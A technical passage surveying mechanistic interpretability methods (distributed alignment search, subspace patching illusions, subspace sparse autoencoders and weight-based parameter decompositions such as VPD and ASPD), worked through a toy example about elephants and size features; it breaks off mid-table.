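Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs a hypothesis. The researcher writes a small program that might describe the model, such as one that looks up an animal's size and decides whether it fits in a car. The researcher then runs the model on a base input ("rabbit") and a source input ("elephant") and copies part of the source activation into the base run:

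$$\hat a = a_{\text{base}} + P\,(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})$$

If $P$ projects onto the subspace that holds size, the model should now answer that the rabbit doesn't fit, as the program would if someone overwrote its size variable. Training adjusts $P$ to make this answer as likely as possible and keeps the model's weights fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the program's answer (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*).

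DAS can find very compact variables. In one standard test, Mary and John go shopping, John hands someone a drink, and GPT-2 Small has to name Mary as the recipient. To do so, the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second in the original pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues found a single direction in the layer 8 activation that controls this variable with 70% accuracy (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024).

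In the original method, the researcher must choose the number of dimensions. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns that number during training, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) explains. A 2026 successor, CDAS, changes the training target so that the patched run should match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token.

When DAS looks for several variables together, it normally assigns them perpendicular subspaces. Grant and colleagues allow any invertible linear map in place of a rotation, so their subspaces need not be perpendicular, but the dimensions must still add up to the size of the activation. Four dimensions therefore have room for only four scalar variables, too few for the eight in the animal example. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that interchange intervention accuracy assumes different variables occupy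 separate activations, which may be false in real networks. A researcher can avoid this restriction by searching for "elephant" and "size" separately, since nothing forces the results to be perpendicular.

### Splitting the space without a hypothesis

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces using only activations. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), relies on the fact that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "cat". A model can pack such alternatives tightly into one subspace because they never interfere. Features that occur together can interfere, so the model benefits from keeping them perpendicular.

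NDM learns a rotation of the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into groups. It finds each activation's nearest neighbor using only one group's coordinates at a time, and training adjusts the rotation to make the distances between neighbors small. A correct split makes these distances small because each subspace then contains only a few alternatives, whereas a subspace that mixes unrelated variables contains every combination of their values, so its points are more spread out. The method starts with small groups and merges two of them if they still share too much information.

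Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on known circuits in GPT-2 Small. They changed one piece of information, such as the previous word, and measured how strongly the effect of patching was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 to 1, NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE features and 0.21 for a random rotation. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. Some individual scores were lower, down to 0.38 for one measure of where the model stores the subject's position.

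Huang and Hahn also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, texts that contradict facts it learned in training, such as one in which Max Planck wins the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model repeated the text's answer about 60% of the time. When they patched one 256-dimensional subspace with its value for an invented person, the model repeated the text's answer every time. The model seems to use this subspace to recall facts and a 64-dimensional one to copy from the text.

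All NDM subspaces are perpendicular, so the method can't return both "elephant" and "size". In Bushnaq's large model, the thousand animals mostly exclude one another and the attributes depend on which animal is present, so NDM would probably return one large animal subspace. In the small example, NDM has no basis for choosing either set of directions, because if text mentions the four animals equally often, any two animal readings share 0.12 bits of information, and so do any two attribute readings. Huang and Hahn suggest that requiring strictly perpendicular subspaces may be one reason some of their small subspaces had no clear meaning. Their groups also start at 32 dimensions, which is too coarse for a variable like sentiment.

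### Rings, curves and local regions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found a circle that represents the days of the week. It is a feature manifold, a curved set of points on which a feature's values lie. The circle has one dimension, but the smallest subspace that contains it has two, and a node must include both. If the circle has radius 1 and a researcher treats its two coordinates as separate features, patching only the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$. This point is 1.41 from the centre and never represents a day. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any manifold, patching single coordinates eventually produces points off the manifold.

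Ordinary SAEs tend to break multidimensional features into pieces. Two vectors are enough to cover a circle if both can be active, but if only one can be active at a time, covering it to within 10% of its radius takes 16, even with negative coefficients. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the number needed with one active vector grows much faster for features with more dimensions. They therefore train an SAE whose dictionary entries are small subspaces. Their version for GPT-2 Small has 4,096 groups of six vectors, with 20 groups active at a time.

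The groups worked well for families of concepts such as months, colours and animals. Absorption fell from 46.4% for the best ordinary SAE to 23.9%. The group that detected a family also identified which member was present 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9%. In Mistral 7B, one group contained all the months, arranged in a ring in calendar order. Adding a vector from a group for months raised the probability that the model would name a month next from 5.6% to 78.7%. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs.

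One of the GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. A circuit that reads only seasons would have an edge from this group, but the edge's label would not show which part the circuit uses. Groups were also somewhat harder to describe in words than single entries. With groups of two vectors instead of six, absorption became a problem again, rising to 43.4%.

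Dalili and Mahdavi's method allows overlap. The groups have 24,576 vectors in total and the activation has only 768 dimensions, so the groups' subspaces can't all be perpendicular. But the method adds up the active groups to reproduce the activation, and its theory assumes that the angles are close to 90°. If $\mu$ is the largest cosine between directions in different subspaces, the recovery guarantee they cite holds only when fewer than $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$ subspaces are active. For elephant and size, $\mu$ is ½ and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover any input on which both are active.

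*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into local regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace. The subspaces of different regions can overlap because the method never has to add them all together. A region for elephants could have one direction for an elephant's size, with the coordinate measured from the region's centre. An elephant with ¼ more size than usual would have a local coordinate of ¼, while the size reader gets ¾ because the centre contributes the other ½. To draw the size circuit, a researcher would have to add the centre's contribution separately for each region.

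### How patching a subspace can mislead

A subspace can pass the patching test even if the model does not use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The signal travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ is disconnected, meaning that it varies but does not affect the output, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

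Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch succeeds even though it leaves $h_3$ unchanged. It uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which the network never does by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. They trained a DAS direction on the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching all the neurons together slightly increased it. The layer's output weights compress 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Removing the part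 of the direction that lies in these dimensions shrank the effect to 13.5%.

They recommend this removal as a general check and don't reject DAS. When they trained a direction on the layer's full activation instead of its neurons, it kept nearly all its effect after a similar removal, and other experiments supported its role in the circuit.

Wu and colleagues, including several creators of DAS, replied that "illusion" is the wrong word. In their view, these are facts about how networks represent information, and a convincing real case would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. They also argued that the check would reject the correct direction in the copying network. The $h_3$ direction is $(0,0,1)$, and the part of it that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

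That calculation uses a vector with length less than one. Patching along a subspace requires rescaling the vector to length one, which makes the output 5, so the correct direction passes. But the halfway direction passes too, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space and any successful direction reduces to it. The copying network therefore doesn't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the roles in this network are partly artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the correct direction with the illusory one. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as a layer's neurons and the activation that bypasses them.

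The reply's criticism of the experiments is stronger. The neuron direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend the 46.7% figure by arguing that several parts of a circuit often contribute to the same function, and that three contributions of this size would reliably change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could have memorised the answer.

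### Whether real models have such pathways

Grant and colleagues asked when an unnatural activation matters, instead of arguing over the word "illusion". A patch is harmless for most purposes if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if that part activates a hidden pathway. They trained DAS with an extra penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the activations more natural without reducing accuracy.

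In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to measure how often DAS exploits them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. For the kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their usual range, DAS relied mainly on the added pathways in 81 to 100% of its successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she". These false successes could not be identified by how far the patched activations were from natural ones. On this task, the patched activations in false successes were usually closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes.

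In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons being outside their usual range. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons. Their test is unreliable for pathways that use normal neuron values in unusual combinations, so the low figures don't rule out such pathways.

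*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a simpler baseline, the effect of copying the whole activation from the source run at the same place. This requires no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on. When an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the copying network, patching the halfway direction raises the output by 4, patching the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane lowers it by 4, and patching $h_3$ raises it by 4.

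Such excesses are very common. Across fourteen models, using DAS with its usual training loss to patch the last activation before the output typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of copying the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, so that it aimed to match the effect of copying the whole activation, the typical difference fell to 3%. Earlier in the network, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Much of this excess disappeared when they held the attention patterns fixed, which suggests that the patches make later positions attend to places they would otherwise ignore. At the 4,300 places where the network itself passed on no measurable effect, DAS usually had a small effect, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

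Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than the whole activation, reducing the preference for the correct name by 140.7% compared with 123.6%. This doesn't make the direction illusory, since a direction tilted only slightly away from the right one can also have too large an effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect that the network never produces by itself is an illusion or a discovery. The distinction hardly matters for steering a model. But a circuit graph is supposed to describe what happens on ordinary inputs, so Makelov and colleagues' warning is right for circuit graphs, even if "illusion" is too strong a word.

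The tilt also affects the search for overlapping features. Suppose we use DAS to find the size direction in the four-animal example, with a rabbit as the base and an elephant as the source. The two activations differ by $(1,1,0,0)$. Copying this whole difference raises the size reading by 1, and so does copying only its component along the true size direction. But copying the component along $(0.92, 0.38, 0, 0)$, which is tilted towards wildness, raises the reading by $1.31 \times 0.92 = 1.21$, so training with a loss that rewards larger effects favours this direction. It is 49° from the elephant direction, while the true size direction is 60° from it, so using the tilted direction would overestimate how much the size and elephant features overlap.

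Aiming for an effect of exactly 1 removes the excess but may still give the wrong direction. On this pair, size alone and an equal mixture of size and wildness both have an effect of 1. A pair with a parrot as the base distinguishes them, because the parrot is already as wild as the elephant. On that pair, size alone still raises the reading by 1, but the mixture raises it by only ½.

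## Splitting the weights to find what each circuit reads and writes

SAEs and most subspace searches start from a layer's activations, and a researcher then has to work out which circuits read them. Bushnaq ended his LessWrong post by proposing to reverse this order, first splitting the model's weights into separate, simple circuits and then treating whatever those circuits read and write as the features. He argued that this would reveal both the animals and the attributes in the animal model.

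The proposal avoids the additive assumption because it adds up weights instead of features. Take again the layer in which the elephant reader writes $m$ ("afraid of mice") and the size reader writes $c$ ("hard to fit in a car"). With the read directions $e = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $s = (1,0,0,0)$, the layer's weight matrix $W$ and its output on an activation $a$ are

$$W = m\,e^{\top} + c\,s^{\top}, \qquad Wa = (e \cdot a)\,m + (s \cdot a)\,c.$$

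Each term in $W$ pairs one write direction with one read direction, so it has rank one. The two terms add up to $W$ exactly, so nothing is counted twice even though $e$ and $s$ overlap.

But the same matrix can be split in infinitely many other ways, most of which match no circuit. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose a split.

### From whole networks to rank-one components

The first method of this kind was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Dan Braun, Bushnaq and others published in early 2025. APD splits a network into components that each contain a value for every weight. The components have to add up to the original weights, each input should require as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few matrices and has a low rank. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters,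 keeps the top $k$, and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. Every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. APD finds the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings, and nobody knows the right $k$ for a real model in advance. Gradients are often a poor guide to how much a component matters.

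Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one components. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, such a component takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. SPD also replaces the gradients with a more direct definition of importance. A component is unimportant on an input if ablating it by any amount doesn't change the output. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model the team tried, including two that were too hard for APD.

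SPD tests its components by ablating them at random, but a decomposition that holds up under random ablations can still fail badly under a few particular ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst ablations in a language model, they found some that made its predictions worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore includes such a search in training.

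### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Component $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the components leave out, so the sum is always exact.

A second network, the causal importance function, then estimates how much each component is needed. It takes in the model's activations from all layers and positions, and outputs a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each component at each position. In the published run it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

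Training tests these estimates by running the model with altered weights. Each component is multiplied by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 always stays at full strength. One with importance 0 can have any strength between 0 and 1, and one with importance 0.4 any strength between 0.4 and 1. The remainder always has importance 0, so the model has to work without it. Whatever the values of $r_c$, the output should barely change.

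Nobody can try every combination, so VPD uses two kinds of mask. Some have random values of $r_c$, as in SPD. For the others, an optimiser adjusts the values to make the output as wrong as possible. The full loss has five terms:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the worst masks that the optimiser finds |
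| Importance minimality | high importances, through the sum of all $g_c^{\,p}$ |
| Frequency minimality | components that are important on many positions |
| Remainder size | large entries in $\Delta$ |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty at $p=2$ but 0.40 at $p=0.4$, so by the end the penalty is close to a count of the components in use.

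Frequency minimality deals with a flaw in using rank as a measure of simplicity. Two unrelated circuits that write to the same direction can fit in a single rank-one matrix, since $u v_A^{\top} + u v_B^{\top} = u(v_A+v_B)^{\top}$. If the model uses only one of them at a time, the importance penalty does not favor separating them. The frequency penalty for a component that is important on $n$ positions is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This expression is 9,967 for one component that is important on 1,000 positions and totals 8,969 for two that are important on 500 each, so splitting lowers the penalty.

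### Why unneeded components must be removable in any combination

Removing all the unneeded components at once and checking that the output stays the same is too lenient a test, as the four-animal example shows. Suppose a decomposition has split the elephant reader into four components, one for each attribute. On a rabbit sentence they contribute −¼, −¼, ¼ and ¼ to the elephant reading, which correctly add up to 0. Removing all four changes nothing, so this test would count them all as unneeded. But removing only the components for size and wildness raises the elephant reading to ½. VPD's rule therefore counts all four as important on rabbit sentences, which gives this split a high penalty. The undivided elephant reader gets 0 from a rabbit, so it adds no penalty there.

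Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme case, a decomposition with a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component produces the right output on its own text and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. With all the unneeded components removed, the outputs would be perfect, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that describes nothing inside the network. It would fail the stricter test because turning some of the unneeded components back on would ruin the outputs.

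The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's behaviour on one sentence and another set explains its behaviour on a second, the model should still work on both sentences with both sets switched on.

However, the rule is too strict if taken literally for a network with superposition. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each disturb a value by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. The disturbances cancel, but a mask that removes only the downward ones leaves an error of 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues would still call these circuits unimportant. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore apply the same masks to every text in a batch, so that the optimiser cannot tailor the masks to the noise in one text. They do not claim to know how much robustness is enough.

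### Would VPD find the elephant and size readers?

Even with this rule, the correct split is not always the one that needs the fewest components on each sentence. Suppose a later threshold blocks any amount of $m$ below ¾. The elephant reader then has no effect on a sentence about a large house, where it reads only ½. The correct split therefore needs two components on an elephant sentence and one on any other.

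In a rival split, the first component reads the elephant direction and writes $m + \tfrac12 c$. The second reads the rest of the size direction, $s - \tfrac12 e = (\tfrac34, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, and writes $c$. These components also add up to $W$. On an elephant sentence, the second component reads 0, so only the first is needed.

| Components | Elephant | Another animal | Large house | Passes VPD's rule |
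|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: $m\,e^{\top}$ and $c\,s^{\top}$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Rival: $(m+\tfrac12 c)\,e^{\top}$ and $c\,(s-\tfrac12 e)^{\top}$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Double-counting: $(m+\tfrac12 c)\,e^{\top}$ and $c\,s^{\top}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

The importance penalty favours the correct split only if large houses are more common than elephants. The frequency penalty raises this threshold slightly. With the published settings, if elephants appear at 100 of 1,000 relevant positions, large houses need to appear at about 124. Real text should usually meet this condition, since far more sentences mention the size of something than mention elephants. But an attribute that applied to little besides one animal would probably be merged with that animal.

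The last row of the table would need the fewest active components, and it is close to what a transcoder learns when it merges the size circuit into its animal entries. VPD's rule excludes it because switching on the size component during an elephant sentence, where it is supposedly unneeded, makes the layer write $m + c$ instead of $m + \tfrac12 c$.

In Bushnaq's large model, the same rule prevents a decomposition from merging size into the components for all thousand animals. Each component would have to write its own animal's size. But a thousand directions spread evenly over fifty dimensions overlap so much that, with all the components on, an elephant sentence would produce 20 times the right amount of $c$. The remainder would have to subtract the excess, but the output has to stay correct without the remainder. VPD could still merge size into the components for a few dozen animals whose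 directions are nearly perpendicular, as in the rival split.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, which they trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They split 24 of its weight matrices, leaving out the ones that convert tokens to activations and back. Of the 38,912 components they started with, 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in the text, 205 of them had importance above zero.

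The original model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, is 2.71. Removing only the remainder and leaving every component at full strength gives a loss of 2.72. Random masks raise it to 2.84. Keeping only the components with an importance above zero gives 2.94, and keeping only those above 0.5 gives 3.02. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens, and 3.02 to choosing among about 20.

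That difference is larger than it sounds, because the model had already reached 3.02 after only 8% of its training computation. The corresponding figure for an SAE with 16 million entries, inserted into a single layer of GPT-4, was 10%. VPD's figure is for all 24 matrices at once, which is harder, but the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size.

VPD's components were also about as interpretable as ordinary transcoder entries in an intruder test, where a language model has to pick out the one text on which a component is inactive from several on which it is active. The result depends on ignoring importances below 0.1.

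Giving VPD more capacity did not produce more components. The team ran it with half, one, two and four times the usual number of slots, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 components were active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 is based on a different criterion.) Transcoders, by contrast, filled nearly all their slots. In the smaller of two transcoders, 57% of the entries had several close matches in the larger one, which is a sign of splitting, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

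Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD avoids splitting in principle as well as in practice. Their argument covers splits into many overlapping components, which would disturb one another when switched on, but not splits along perpendicular directions. If the size reader is split into one component for each of the four animals, the three unneeded ones read exactly 0 and can be removed freely. The frequency penalty favors this split if nearly all the text is about those animals. So the flat count is good evidence about this model, but the guarantee is weaker than they suggest.

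### Attention across several heads

VPD can also split attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders handle less well. Researchers usually analyze attention one head at a time, but most VPD components span all the heads in a layer.

The clearest example is attention to the previous token. One head in the model's second layer, which a researcher might call the "previous token head", does this most strongly, but VPD found a mechanism that several heads share. It consists of one component in the layer's query weights, active on 97% of tokens, and one in its key weights, active on almost 100%. The two components interact most strongly at short distances. Ablating the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while ablating any other query component had no visible effect.

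A second query component responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and interacts with key components for "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". They also produce false positives, sometimes linking a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The earlier evidence that heads moving information from the previous token use separate subspaces also comes from this layer, but it is weaker than the term "non-overlapping" in the paper's section heading implies. On the measure used, two random heads of this size would have an overlap of about 0.14, before weighting by how much the activations vary in each direction. Compared with suitably weighted random heads, the real heads read from subspaces that overlap about as much or slightly less, and write to subspaces that overlap about as much or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call the effects very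 weak. Chance-level overlap does not show that the heads divide the space between them, so this layer provides little evidence for or against the additive assumption.

The decomposition would allow a much better test. It contains thousands of labeled read directions, and the team has released it, so a researcher could apply the inner-product step of the diagnostic procedure to it. A clear overlap between concept readers and attribute readers would be the first direct support for Bushnaq's guess.

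### How far to trust the components

The decomposition survives a short search for bad masks but not a long one. The team measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's, with 0 meaning no difference:

| Optimisation steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. So some ways of removing supposedly unneeded components leave the model far worse than guessing. Some of this may come from exploiting noise, which matters little, but the team believes much better robustness is achievable.

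VPD's advantage over transcoders also depends on how the transcoders are trained. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts. But VPD learns from the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to match each layer. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2 under the conditions they had been trained for, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for VPD.

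Those transcoders, however, worked well only on the kind of activations they were trained on. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations at every layer received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the increase in loss jumped to around 3. Transcoders trained on activations with errors did badly on clean ones, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying the layers. VPD's results hardly changed between conditions. This consistency matters more for circuit analysis than a slightly lower loss, because a graph should describe the layer itself rather than a substitute.

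A more serious problem for Bushnaq's proposal is that the read directions vary between runs. When the team matched each component to the closest one from a run with a different random seed, cosine similarity averaged 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions. Untrained components score 0.13, and ordinary transcoders score 0.81 on the corresponding measure. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, the components of a single run are not enough to identify the features. A researcher who finds a component that reads "elephant" would want to find it again with another seed before drawing conclusions about its angle to "size".

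### Decomposing only part of a model

VPD takes a lot of compute, and one way to reduce this is to explain only some of the model's behaviour. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) choose a set of target texts and split only the weights the model needs for them. Everything else stays in the remainder, which is switched on for ordinary text and can be ablated on the target texts.

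They extracted the part of the same four-layer model that predicts CSS, the code that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. A model made of only these components still predicted CSS fairly well but failed at English and Python.

Their most convincing experiment used a 12-layer model and two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". In two pairs of components, they swapped the write directions and left the read directions unchanged. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its other predictions hardly changed. The training had not optimized the components for such swaps. So in this case, at least, the components correctly captured what the model reads and what it writes in response.

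The ordinary text was essential. When Vigouroux and Sharkey used only the two target lines, the components reproduced the outputs but had strong side effects on other text. Activations from two lines cover only a small part of the space, so training leaves the read directions arbitrary outside that part. Decomposing the four-animal model on elephant sentences alone would cause the same problem. The elephant and size readings would always be 1 and ½, so nothing would distinguish the two read directions.

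Redundancy is an unsolved problem for both versions. If a network does the same job in two places, a decomposition may reproduce the network's behaviour while leaving out one of those places.

### Larger models, and a dictionary again

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took a different route to larger models. Their Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) trains a dictionary and a set of weight components together, and pairs them one to one. Component $c$ is on when dictionary entry $c$ has a positive coefficient $h_c$, and off otherwise:

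$$\hat y = \sum_{c\,:\,h_c > 0} (v_c \cdot a)\, u_c$$

Here $\hat y$ should match the output of the weight matrix, and the dictionary entries, weighted by their coefficients, should add up to the model's activation. Unlike VPD, this method doesn't have to send a signal back through all the later layers, because its training target is the matrix's own output.

The method worked on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In an intruder test with a chance level of 0.20, the results were:

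| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Deleting ASPD components from Qwen's weights was also 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random ones, while for VPD the figure was 0.9.

VPD may be capable of better scores than these. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the strength of the importance penalty often needs tuning for each model, and Cao and colleagues used the same strength for all three models. They also tried adjusting it automatically, but that didn't help. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised VPD's score on GPT-2 Small to 0.53 but left it near chance on the larger models. So VPD does not seem to work on models of this size without further development.

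ASPD keeps part of the additive assumption, because it requires dictionary entries to add up to the activation. But it doesn't require the coefficients to equal the values that the circuits read. The read directions $v_c$ are free, and a coefficient determines only whether its component is on, not what the component reads. On an elephant sentence, for example, the dictionary could set "elephant" to 1 and "size" to 0.01, which reproduces the activation almost perfectly. Both components would be on, and would read 1 and ½.

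But ASPD also limits how many entries can be active, and the extra 0.01 does not help a sparse dictionary, so the dictionary leaves size at zero on elephant sentences. This switches off the size component, and the elephant component has to write $m + \tfrac12 c$ by itself. The result is the double-counting split from the earlier table, with one component for every kind of sentence. VPD rules this out by requiring that unneeded components can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped that requirement, and the requirement that the components add up to the weights, because both mostly lowered the scores of their transcoder version. They still think removability is valuable and leave it for future work. An intruder test would not reveal the double counting, because a component that is active only on elephants is easy to recognise whatever it writes.

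GPT-2 Small, the one model that they split completely, offers weak evidence of readers at both levels. They traced the circuit that predicts "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. In the value weights of one head, two components are active on "John", one that responds to "John" specifically and one that responds to names in general. The first feeds an output component for words that follow names like John, and the second feeds one for words that follow any name. If general features were absorbed into specific ones, as the argument above suggests for size and "elephant", we would expect the general component to be inactive here, but it is active. The angle between the two read directions would show whether this is the overlap that Bushnaq had in mind or just a label for the specific name stored beside the category.

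### What remains complicated in the graph

Suppose a decomposition finds the correct components for the four-animal example. The elephant reader and the size reader are then two nodes, with values of 1 and ½ on an elephant sentence. Their inputs come from the components in earlier layers that wrote the activation. Suppose there is one such component for each animal, which responds to the animal's name and writes its direction. The weight of an edge is the dot product of the write direction and the read direction, which gives the same weights as in the graph that used animals as nodes. The elephant reader has a single edge, but the size reader still has one from every animal, so splitting the weights does not simplify this part of the graph. In Bushnaq's large model, the size reader would have a thousand edges.

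Splitting the weights does change what the edges mean. The activation is still a sum, but its terms are what earlier components wrote, and the readers don't have to correspond to those terms. The elephant writer can therefore supply the full value of both readers, with no halving or double counting. The rank argument against eight features in four dimensions does not apply, because it depends on each reader getting its value from a single node of its own. The thousand edges also correctly record how large the model takes each animal to be. A model that works out size from an animal's name has to store that information somewhere.

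The larger gain comes from making the size reader a single node with one read direction. A researcher can then see that it responds to houses as well as elephants, instead of having to infer this from the signs of a thousand edges. Every later circuit that uses its output connects to that one node.

All this assumes that training would find the right components, and no published study seems to have trained a model like Bushnaq's and decomposed it. The toy models in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* test superposition, compressed computation and features spread over several layers, but none has two groups of circuits that read the same dimensions along different directions. It would take little compute to train a small network on sentences about four animals and some houses, vary the proportions, and run VPD on each version. If the calculation above is right, VPD should return the elephant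 and size readers when houses are clearly more common than elephants, and the rival split when houses are rarer.

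## Computing attributions and testing the resulting circuit

A circuit graph needs a number on every edge, whether its nodes are dictionary entries, subspaces or weight components. Most methods get this number from a gradient, which takes little compute to calculate for thousands of nodes at once. Researchers then test the graph by ablation. Overlapping features cause problems both in calculating the edge numbers and in testing the graph.

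### The standard attribution rule

Let $F(a)$ be the quantity to explain, such as a later circuit's reading or the score of the next word. Its gradient $\nabla F$ is a list of slopes, one for each entry of the activation. If node $j$ has the value $c_j$ and adds the vector $d_j$ per unit of that value, its attribution is

$$A_j = c_j\,(\nabla F \cdot d_j).$$

When $F$ is a reading along $r$, the gradient is simply $r$, and the rule gives the edges of the earlier animal graphs. The attributions of all the nodes add up to

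$$\sum_j A_j = \nabla F \cdot \sum_j c_j d_j.$$

The attributions are meant to explain the linearised total, $\nabla F \cdot a$, which is the amount $F$ would fall if the activation $a$ shrank to zero while the gradient stayed constant. Their sum equals this total for every possible $F$ only if $\sum_j c_j d_j = a$, which is the additive assumption.

In the elephant sentence, the nodes are "elephant" and "size", with the values 1 and ½ that the circuits read. The size reader gets ½. By the rule, the elephant node contributes 1 × ½ = ½ and the size node contributes ½ × 1 = ½, so the attributions add up to 1, twice the actual reading.

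An error node would hide the mistake. It holds the difference between the activation and the sum of the other nodes, here $a - e - \tfrac12 s = (-\tfrac12, 0, 0, 0)$, and it contributes −½ to the size reader. An error node always makes the total correct, so a correct total is not evidence that the graph's nodes are separate parts of the activation.

### Ablating features that overlap

Suppose the researcher distrusts gradients and removes features from the activation instead, by subtracting the activation's projection onto each feature's direction.

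| Removed from the elephant's activation | Activation left | Size reading | Elephant reading |
|---|---|---|---|
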